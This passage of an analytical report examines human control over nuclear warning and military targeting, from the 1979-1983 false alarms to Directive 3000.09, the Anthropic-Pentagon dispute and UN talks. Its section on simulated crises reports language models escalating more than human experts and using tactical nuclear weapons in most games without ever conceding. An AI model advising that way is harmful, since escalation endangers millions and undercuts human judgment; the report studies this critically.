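The system thus produced a warning of a possible threat about every four days, and none was an attack. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a quiet day is one in a million, and a real attack would always reach the second level. Other events reached that level about once every 137 days, so only about one such alarm in 7,300 would be real. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, about one alarm in eight would be real. The officers' displays could be identical in both cases, so analysts have to consider the political situation as well as the data.

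Commanders choose how many false alarms to tolerate. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a Strategic Command instruction from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. The instruction allowed more false reports of short-range missiles in a regional war in return for speed, but required unambiguous warning of an attack on the United States. Operators of the regional system had to take two separate actions before sending a report, though a site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis or war. This change saves time when a real missile is most likely, but it also removes a safeguard at a time when a false report could do the most damage.

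### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 the displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of attack, showed a mass Soviet missile raid because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. More than 200 of the missiles appeared to come from submarines.

Officers at other command posts received some sensor data directly, so they could compare it with NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. Officers noticed such contradictions within a minute, and a threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six. These details come from a report by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, which Odom forwarded for the president in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown said that no nuclear-armed aircraft had gone on alert. But according to the National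 Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

That account also repeats a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary. Odom wakes the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute from calling the president when he learns that the alarm is false. The hour and the numbers fit the alarm of June 1980 better than that of November 1979, so Gates may have misdated the story.

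The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to the president, describes how a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles, then quickly changed to 200. Within two minutes the command told its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, the number was 2,020. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already hit their targets.

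Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers did not believe these numbers. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. A faulty chip was putting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained only zeros. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed no attack.

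Some procedures continued after the officers had stopped believing the warning. A Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. This set off preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Soviet officers who saw American aircraft take off might have taken it as a reason to raise their own alert. The Archive reports that when journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a defence official would not rule it out.

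The fault returned on 6 June, even though engineers had installed a modification to detect it. NORAD then switched computers, changed its message format and added a display of what it was sending to others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews. In 1981 GAO, the congressional audit office, expected such changes to prevent the same errors. But about four years after the alarms, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false reports had not stopped.

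### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov said in interviews years later that he had expected an American first strike to use far more than five missiles. He also knew that engineers had rushed the system into service, and he didn't trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but he could infer little from this because missiles from the United States would not yet have come within their range. He said that he had been far from certain.

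In the American cases, the sensors were right and the error arose between the sensors and the displays, so officers could discover it by checking the sensor data. In the Soviet case, the error came from the sensors, and Petrov had little independent evidence. He had to rely on his idea of what an attack would look like, which would have misled him if the Americans had chosen to start with a few missiles.

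The political situation also gave Petrov less reason to doubt the warning. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared an American attack. But Petrov did not control any weapons. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has questioned whether passing on the warning would have led to a launch, since the leadership could also have doubted it.

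### How much reassurance the alarms provide

Brown told President Carter that the 1979 incident was reassuring overall, because people had overridden the computer's mistake. Chambers and colleagues note that officials have correctly identified every false warning before a president had to decide whether to launch.

This is good evidence that people can catch some machine errors under great pressure, but four successes are too few to tell an excellent system from one that would eventually fail. If officers had a one-in-ten chance of mishandling each threat assessment conference, they would still get through four in a row about 66 per cent of the time. Even with a one-in-two chance, they would do so about 6 per cent of the time.

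The 1980 displays were also unusually easy to disbelieve. A fault that showed a steady, plausible attack on every screen would have been harder to catch, as would one that occurred during a crisis or a real Soviet missile test. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom the Archive cites, similarly argues that defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a mistaken test and overlooked weaknesses in how they had designed the command system.

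The false alarms also don't show how often people would reject a true warning, and nobody can measure this false override rate because there has never been a real attack. Hart and Goldwater doubted whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed stray data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

An AI system could remove the check that worked in 1979 and 1980 if it combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment and sent only that to every command post. All the screens would then agree, even when the assessment was wrong. Officers would still need direct access to each sensor's data and practice in reading it.

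### Perimeter

The Soviet Union prepared for an attack that might kill its leaders before they could respond. Its Perimeter system, developed in the 1970s and 1980s, could send launch orders by radio from special rockets flying over the country. In the version summarised by the National Security Archive, the system could act under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and no contact with political or military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker would then launch the rockets, which would transmit the order to fire to missiles in their silos.

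If this is right, Perimeter combined a rule written in advance with a final human decision. Leaders would have delegated the authority before they died, and sensors would have determined whether the conditions were met. According to the better-supported accounts, the leadership kept people in the system. Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic "dead hand", and some popular accounts describe Perimeter that way. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed. Outsiders don't know how it works now, and the Archive writes that only Russian declassification could settle how it developed.

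People also disagree about whether Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who trusts it can wait for proof of an attack, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader surviving. That removes one reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But the officers in the bunker would have few ways to check the sensors, and Blair was uneasy that the system gave so much responsibility to a few people working with so much automation. A nuclear accident during a communications failure could resemble the conditions for launch. The officers would then have to decide whether their country's leaders were dead or just unreachable.

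### Using AI to inform a decision

Current proposals for AI mostly concern steps before a launch. Software could sort satellite data, look for preparations to fire missiles or suggest responses. A president would still make the decision. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that such software can displace human judgment without changing anyone's formal authority.

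Supporters hope that faster processing will give leaders more time, but checking the software's warnings could take longer than the software saved. People would have to check each reported launch because one false alarm could start a nuclear war. Amoroso and colleagues argue that an officer can't judge from high average accuracy whether a particular warning is right. Machine-learning systems also make mistakes that people would not, as researchers have shown by slightly altering the systems' inputs, and analysts may be unable to find out why the software reached its conclusion.

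In Blair's timetable, the first assessment takes three minutes. If software reduced it to one, and analysts then spent three minutes checking the result, the president would have a minute less to decide. If they skipped the check, the president would gain two minutes but would be relying on the software's assessment that an attack was under way. The president would still give the order, but might by then have little to judge except a summary and a list of options, and the pressures to defer would be at their strongest.

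The case for better warning is stronger when the warning comes earlier. Chambers and colleagues argue that identifying a threat sooner leaves more time to consult advisers and develop options. They recommend better indicators of an adversary's preparations, new sensors and clearer displays, but they don't test whether AI would supply them. If software noticed unusual activity at a missile base two days before a launch, analysts could spend an hour checking it and still have most of the two days left. The objection that checking uses up the time gained therefore applies mainly to the last half-hour.

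How easily officers can check a program's output depends on the program's task. A program could compare the sensors with the displays and report any contradiction, as officers did by telephone in 1980. Officers could confirm its report by looking at both sets of data. A program that reports an attack after combining thousands of faint signals is much harder to check in a few minutes.

### Judging an adversary's intentions

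Leaders usually have longer to judge whether an adversary means to attack, or to decide whether to use force themselves, than they have to assess a missile warning. The extra time helps only if they can find evidence that would change their minds, and there is much less evidence of intentions than of missiles.

The Soviet Union tried to automate part of this judgment in the early 1980s. According to a review that a White House intelligence board completed in 1990, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model that weighed some 40,000 items of military, economic and political data to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet officials thought they needed a score of at least 60 to be safe from a surprise attack, and by 1984 it had fallen to about 45. Nobody could test whether a score of 45 meant that an attack was likely, however precise the number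 looked. The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who worked for British intelligence, later said that the officers reported such signs even when they didn't believe in them.

In 1984, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. According to a 1990 review, the analysts were too confident. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were, so there is no agreed answer for judging whether the analysts, or a machine, got it right.

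AI models for nuclear warning and decisions to go to war are very difficult to validate. Developers have no examples of a nuclear attack by one nuclear power on another and only a few dozen serious crises to test against, whereas they can test a vehicle detector on thousands of trucks. Even if a model judged 30 independent crises correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Real crises are also not independent samples of one stable process, because leaders learn from earlier crises and weapons change. A language model's training data may also include the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis, so a correct "prediction" may be only recall. Developers can invent more crises, but the results then depend on their assumptions about how leaders behave.

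Heng therefore recommends that the institutions using the software teach decision-makers about AI, do more to challenge assumptions, and use audit trails and intelligence partnerships between allies as checks. These proposals need further study, and the allies' intelligence would be an independent check only if it came from different sources and their analysts used different software.

### Language models in simulated crises

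Researchers have begun to test how language models behave as leaders in invented crises. In a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, teams drawn from 214 national security experts chose actions in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion first, the imaginary players agreed with one another too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, although it should have changed them a great deal.

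In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever surrendered or met its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated much more in games with one.

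These results are a reason not to assume that a language model will recommend caution, but they don't show how likely one would be to advise a real government to use nuclear weapons. Payne didn't have human teams play the same games, so his experiment can't separate the models' own tendencies from behaviour that the rules encouraged. The models also acted as leaders, whereas a real system would more likely advise people who could reject its recommendations. A more useful experiment would give officials advice from either a model or a human adviser, include some advice known to be bad, and record how often the officials followed it.

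### Commitments to human control

Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made no joint commitment of this kind. The other four nuclear-armed states have made pledges that cover different parts of the process.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover software that informs the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if its role is critical |
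| White House framework on AI in national security, October 2024 | The same, for decisions by the president to start or end nuclear use | Yes, if its role is critical |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not expressly |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Not expressly |

DiNapoli, writing in 2026, describes the White House framework as current policy and quotes its ban on using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from these actions. Because the framework includes the word "informing", replacing the analysts who assess a missile warning with AI could break the rule even if the president made the final decision, though it might not breach the Biden–Xi statement.

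The commitments also differ in how easily a government could abandon them. A president can replace a White House framework without a vote, while changing the defence act requires Congress. However, the act states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and does not ban particular systems. The Biden–Xi statement was politically important because China had not previously joined the United States in such a pledge, but it is not a treaty.

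None of these commitments provides for inspections. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to verify human control they would need to enter the warning centres, see what each officer sees, and learn how long the officer has to disagree. Nuclear states are unlikely to allow that, since the same information would help an enemy plan an attack.

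## What current law and policy require

The nuclear pledges specify which decisions people must control, but the binding law for conventional weapons is older than the software and doesn't mention humans in the loop, approvals or review times. Whether an attack is lawful depends on its target, the expected harm to civilians and the care the attackers took. Human approval therefore doesn't by itself make a strike lawful, and a strike can be lawful without it.

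### Three duties of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises it. The fullest written version of these rules is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Britain, China and Russia have joined. The United States and Israel have not joined, but they accept the basic duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty.

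Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A former barracks that now serves only as a school doesn't qualify.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio, so two reasonable commanders may disagree about the same strike.

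Attackers must take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military and choosing weapons that spare civilians where possible. They must also call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

Much depends on the word "feasible", which Britain declared it understood to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A ship's crew with 17 seconds to fire can't do much checking. A headquarters that has chosen to hit 1,000 buildings in a day has a weaker claim that it had no time for a second image, because it set the pace itself. Its lawyers could answer that surprise has military value and that spreading the strikes over a week would have lost it, though this argument is stronger for a missile launcher that may drive away than for an office block.

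The protocol gives these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It doesn't require anyone to approve a machine's recommendation after seeing it, and it doesn't set a number of reviewers. A 20-second check may be all that is feasible when a tank is firing at friendly troops, but far too little before an attack on a house where a family may be asleep.

### Verifying a target through a rule

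When an action is pre-approved, nobody examines the particular object before the machine fires. The commander therefore has to verify targets beforehand, by gathering evidence that anything meeting the rule's conditions in that place and period will be a lawful target.

Suppose an armed drone attacks everything it identifies as a missile launcher. It recognises 90 per cent of the launchers it sees and mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher.

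| Area | Launchers present | Civilian lorries present | Launchers attacked | Lorries attacked | Lorries as a share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | 10 | 100 | 9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Edge of a city | 10 | 20,000 | 9 | 20 | 69% |

The drone and the rule are the same in both rows. A commander with these figures could plausibly claim to have verified the targets in the desert, but not near the city, where most of the attacks would hit civilian lorries. Someone therefore has to find out what else is on the road, as well as test the drone.

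The commander's information about the area goes out of date. If the drone searches for targets for ten minutes, the commander can rely on a recent look at the area, but a rule that stays in force for a month depends on a forecast of who will drive through. Limits on time and area are therefore part of the verification. The duty to call off a mistaken attack also affects the rule's design. If a drone may lose radio contact, its rule needs conditions under which it stops itself, because nobody could tell it to stop while contact is lost.

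Proportionality is harder to settle in advance, because the commander has to weigh the civilian harm from striking a launcher that nobody has found yet, and that may be alone in a field or beside a clinic. A rule can exclude targets within a set distance of buildings or refer them to a person. Proportionality is much easier to judge for incoming missiles, since the advantage of stopping one is obvious and the main danger to civilians is usually falling debris.

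Lawyers disagree about which human decision the duties apply to. If the attack begins when someone switches the weapon on, one careful assessment can cover several engagements. If each strike is a separate attack, someone arguably has to assess each one, and under a pre-approved rule that runs for weeks, nobody would. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't resolve the question. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules protecting civilians.

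### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

American policy adds requirements for a weapon's design. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a 2012 version and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

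US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't fix a level. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. Deciding where, when and why to switch on a weapon can be enough. A pre-approved action can therefore comply, and the directive has never required a human in the loop.

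Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for further instructions. Operators need displays they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements address several of the faults investigators found with Patriot.

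An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before forces receive it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part each time, together with the under secretary for research at the first review and the one for acquisition at the second. The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

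- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Defences with a human supervisor that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard from sudden or massed attack, as long as they select only equipment as targets.
- Similar defences for remotely operated or autonomous craft.
- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need, though not the separate legal review.

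The second exemption fits Phalanx, the automatic modes of Aegis, and probably Patriot. This makes sense because these systems have to respond quickly and have been used for decades. But the exemption is for weapons meant to hit equipment, which includes crewed aircraft as well as missiles, so it would also cover the kind of engagement that killed the two men in the Tornado. Exempt weapons still have to meet the requirements on testing and human judgment.

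Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments, was the Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities when the 2023 version of the policy appeared. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit developing any particular weapon. The text grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the additions included ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process. Experts told the publication that the additions made the policy easier to follow but set no major new limits.

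### Why software that recommends targets falls outside it

The directive regulates weapon systems, and Maven does not fire weapons. When a commander approves a building from Maven's list, the commander counts as the operator who selected the target, even if software found the building, labelled it and ranked it first. The cruise missile that hits it is then at most a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from senior review. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to automate functions such as cueing and prioritising targets, provided an operator keeps control of the selection.

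The directive thus treats approval as the point where human judgment enters, but an approval counts whether the reviewer had two minutes or two hours. The directive also regulates weapon design more than shift staffing at headquarters, so a commander could triple the number of nominations without triggering a new review.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would bring much more of the process under review. But a definition that wide could also cover a map or a weather forecast, since both are used to plan strikes. A narrower rule could cover only software whose output names a person or place to attack. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions rather than replace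 them.

Commanders who use this software must still obey the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement, and the Pentagon has had ethical principles for AI since 2020. But none of these requires the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to review a target-ranking program before it goes into service.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, so the memorandum is the best public guide to what may change.

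The order calls for adopting AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it uses the phrase "human oversight" only once, in a criticism of America's competitors. The order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Having a human on the loop would meet that definition, and reviewing the results afterwards and changing the settings might too. The order allows the update to keep the 2023 wording on human judgment but doesn't require it.

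Some of the new policy may stay secret, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex. Congress will probably learn more than the public, because the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain the change. The act for 2025 also requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

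The memorandum also calls for a general policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could cover decision support systems that the directive leaves out. It rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which seems to include the White House framework on keeping people involved in nuclear decisions.

The Pentagon is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to bring scattered drone programmes under a single new command, which is due to be operating by October 2027. Setting it up fully requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

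### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

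In this report's terms, the middle stage is a human on the loop. The doctrine's description of the first stage is slightly misleading, because software already starts many targeting decisions by flagging an object. The important change would be that an attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. A staff shortage that now delays attacks would then let them go ahead unchecked.

The document also warns forces against over-relying on AI output without human oversight. It says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation can't replace human thinking. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson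 said the changes came from a process lasting several years, so the war with Iran may have had little influence on them.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This statement describes present practice, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine chapter, which is about the future. The first claim covers only "critical" decisions, so others could be made without a human in the loop. The second would be false if "AI" included Phalanx's automatic mode.

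A chapter on the future shows what planners expect to need, and those who draft requirements for new systems are likely to read it, but it doesn't authorise anyone to field a weapon. The updated directive will matter more because it determines which systems need senior approval.

### Provisions in Congress

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a US Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its 2026 defence bill. The provisions on human judgment become binding only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, and negotiators often drop or soften provisions when they merge the two chambers' bills.

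The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" currently comes from a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. If Congress wrote this phrase into law, the Pentagon could not remove it without Congress. But the phrase would still be flexible, so a statute that merely repeated it would protect the wording more than any particular amount of human involvement.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

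Suppliers can also limit how an armed force uses their software, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether they should. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of an American technology company.

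Anthropic's case on weapons rests mainly on reliability. NDTV reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology isn't yet dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force. A developer is well placed to make this argument because it knows a good deal about how its model fails. The argument would weaken if the models became reliable enough, unlike an objection to machines ever making the decision.

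The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and commanders, not companies, answer for the use of force. It also argues that a force that builds its planning around one model would be in trouble if the supplier withdrew it during a war or disputed what the contract allowed. The June memorandum turned this concern into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

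Each side's solution has a weakness. A company's terms bind only its own customers, so the Pentagon can avoid them by buying elsewhere. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records agreements in May with eight AI companies for use on classified networks. But "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard where the law has no specific rule, and neither the law of armed conflict nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms on autonomous weapons were stricter than American policy.

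The disputed limit would also have left most of the targeting process unrestricted. The Washington Post reported, according to IANS, that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That use was compatible with a ban on fully autonomous weapons if a person approved each strike. Anthropic's limit, like the directive, therefore depended on a final human decision but didn't guarantee that the person had time to make it well.

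The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. Neither interim ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

Without naming Anthropic, the June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Waivers can last up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that wish to limit the government's use of their products. The text is narrower, since a company that asked for a limit once and then dropped the request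 would not have shown a repeated pattern. Even so, a supplier that insists on limits now takes a considerable commercial risk.

### Britain, Israel, NATO and China

Other governments' published positions also stop short of requiring someone to approve every attack.

| | Published position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" | How much involvement each context needs |
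| Israel | Says analysts must examine each target independently when they use its intelligence database | How long an examination takes, and what applies to other systems |
| NATO | Six principles for AI, including responsibility, traceability and the ability to switch a system off | How each member applies them |
| China | Has called unacceptable those autonomous weapons that nobody can control or stop | Most weapons that a person can switch off |

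The position Britain set out in 2022 resembles the American one, because "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate". British policy may be loosening. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item, mentions in one sentence a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This is weak evidence that Britain plans such a change, and it doesn't show that a decision has been made. The significance of the change would also depend heavily on whether "choose" means recommending targets to an officer or attacking them.

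Israel made its statement in response to the Lavender allegations. The statement sounds stricter than the American directive because it applies to each target, but unnamed officers dispute that units followed it.

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in defence in 2021. They guide its members but don't replace national rules, so two allies working from the same target list may have different approval procedures.

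China's definition is the narrowest. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, have no human control at any stage, can't be stopped, strike indiscriminately and evolve by themselves. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, a ban would exclude almost every existing system, including any that fires automatically but has an off switch.

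### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

In September 2026 a group of government experts negotiated a text on what an agreement might contain. IANS, summarising the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day and removed a provision that would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. That provision was the closest the text came to requiring case-by-case approval, and it might have covered software such as Maven as well as weapons. The diplomats also removed requirements for weapons to be predictable and reliable. References to explainability and traceability were also removed, although the United States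 had endorsed both as a member of NATO.

The final text still describes human control and judgment as necessary for complying with international law, and it restricts weapons that can't operate within the law of armed conflict. But it lets each state decide what form that control takes, much as existing law does.

The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision, to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol.

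Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reported that the talks on a binding treaty had collapsed after Russian objections. Both descriptions are defensible, because the parties have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument but haven't agreed that it will be binding. Reports differ on who was responsible. Reuters, as relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, named the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of the proposed rules.

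The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under it, a ship could still use an automatic defence against missiles, subject to limits, but nobody could send out a drone to find and kill soldiers on its own. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to support negotiating an instrument, more than belong to the convention.

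Those states could negotiate outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined either of the earlier treaties.

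## Where the boundary should lie

Current rules largely leave armed forces to decide which actions to pre-approve and which to approve case by case. One way to choose is to estimate the average loss from each arrangement. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed this method for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. The estimate depends on how often each would miss a fault or raise a false alarm, how common faults are, and how much benefit or harm results from right and wrong decisions.

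### Comparing expected losses

For a machine's recommendations, the comparison needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong.
- H is the harm from acting on a wrong one.
- M is the loss from failing to act on a right one.
- c is the catch rate.
- q is the share of right actions lost because reviewers reject them or approve them too late.

H and M can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

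| Arrangement | Expected loss per recommendation |
|---|---|
| Act automatically | pH |
| Have a person review it | p(1 − c)H + (1 − p)qM |
| Never act | (1 − p)M |

Automatic action does harm only when the recommendation is wrong. Human review still allows wrong actions when reviewers miss errors, and it also prevents some correct ones. Never acting prevents all actions, whether wrong or correct.

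Here are two invented cases: a ship defending itself against missiles and a planned strike on a building. The strike appears twice, once with good reviewers and once with poor ones.

| | Ship defence | Planned strike, good review | Planned strike, poor review |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| H | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| M | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss from acting automatically | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
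| Loss from review | 50 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Loss from never acting | 99 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the ship, a wrong shot is as bad as a missed missile. Only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, but if officers must approve each shot, half the right ones come too late or never. Automation is therefore much better here. With these reviewers, approval would be better only if fewer than about one right shot in 200 were lost this way.

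In the planned strike, a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a missed opportunity. Human review is the best option if reviewers catch half the errors. If they catch only a tenth, leaving the building alone is the best of the three options and automation is the worst. Poor review may therefore justify improving the review or holding back, but in this case it does not justify automation.

Review is better than automation when the harm it prevents, pcH, exceeds the value of the right actions it loses, (1 − p)qM. In the planned strike, review needs a catch rate above 9 per cent to be better than automation and above 19 per cent to be better than leaving the building alone. At 10 per cent, the rough upper estimate for the check that officers described for Lavender, review would be better than automation but worse than leaving the building alone.

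In both columns where review does badly, c equals q, meaning reviewers reject the same share of right and wrong recommendations and do no better than someone who rejects at random. Their expected loss falls between the losses from automation and from never acting, so one of those two is at least as good as review. Review can be the best arrangement only if c is larger than q.

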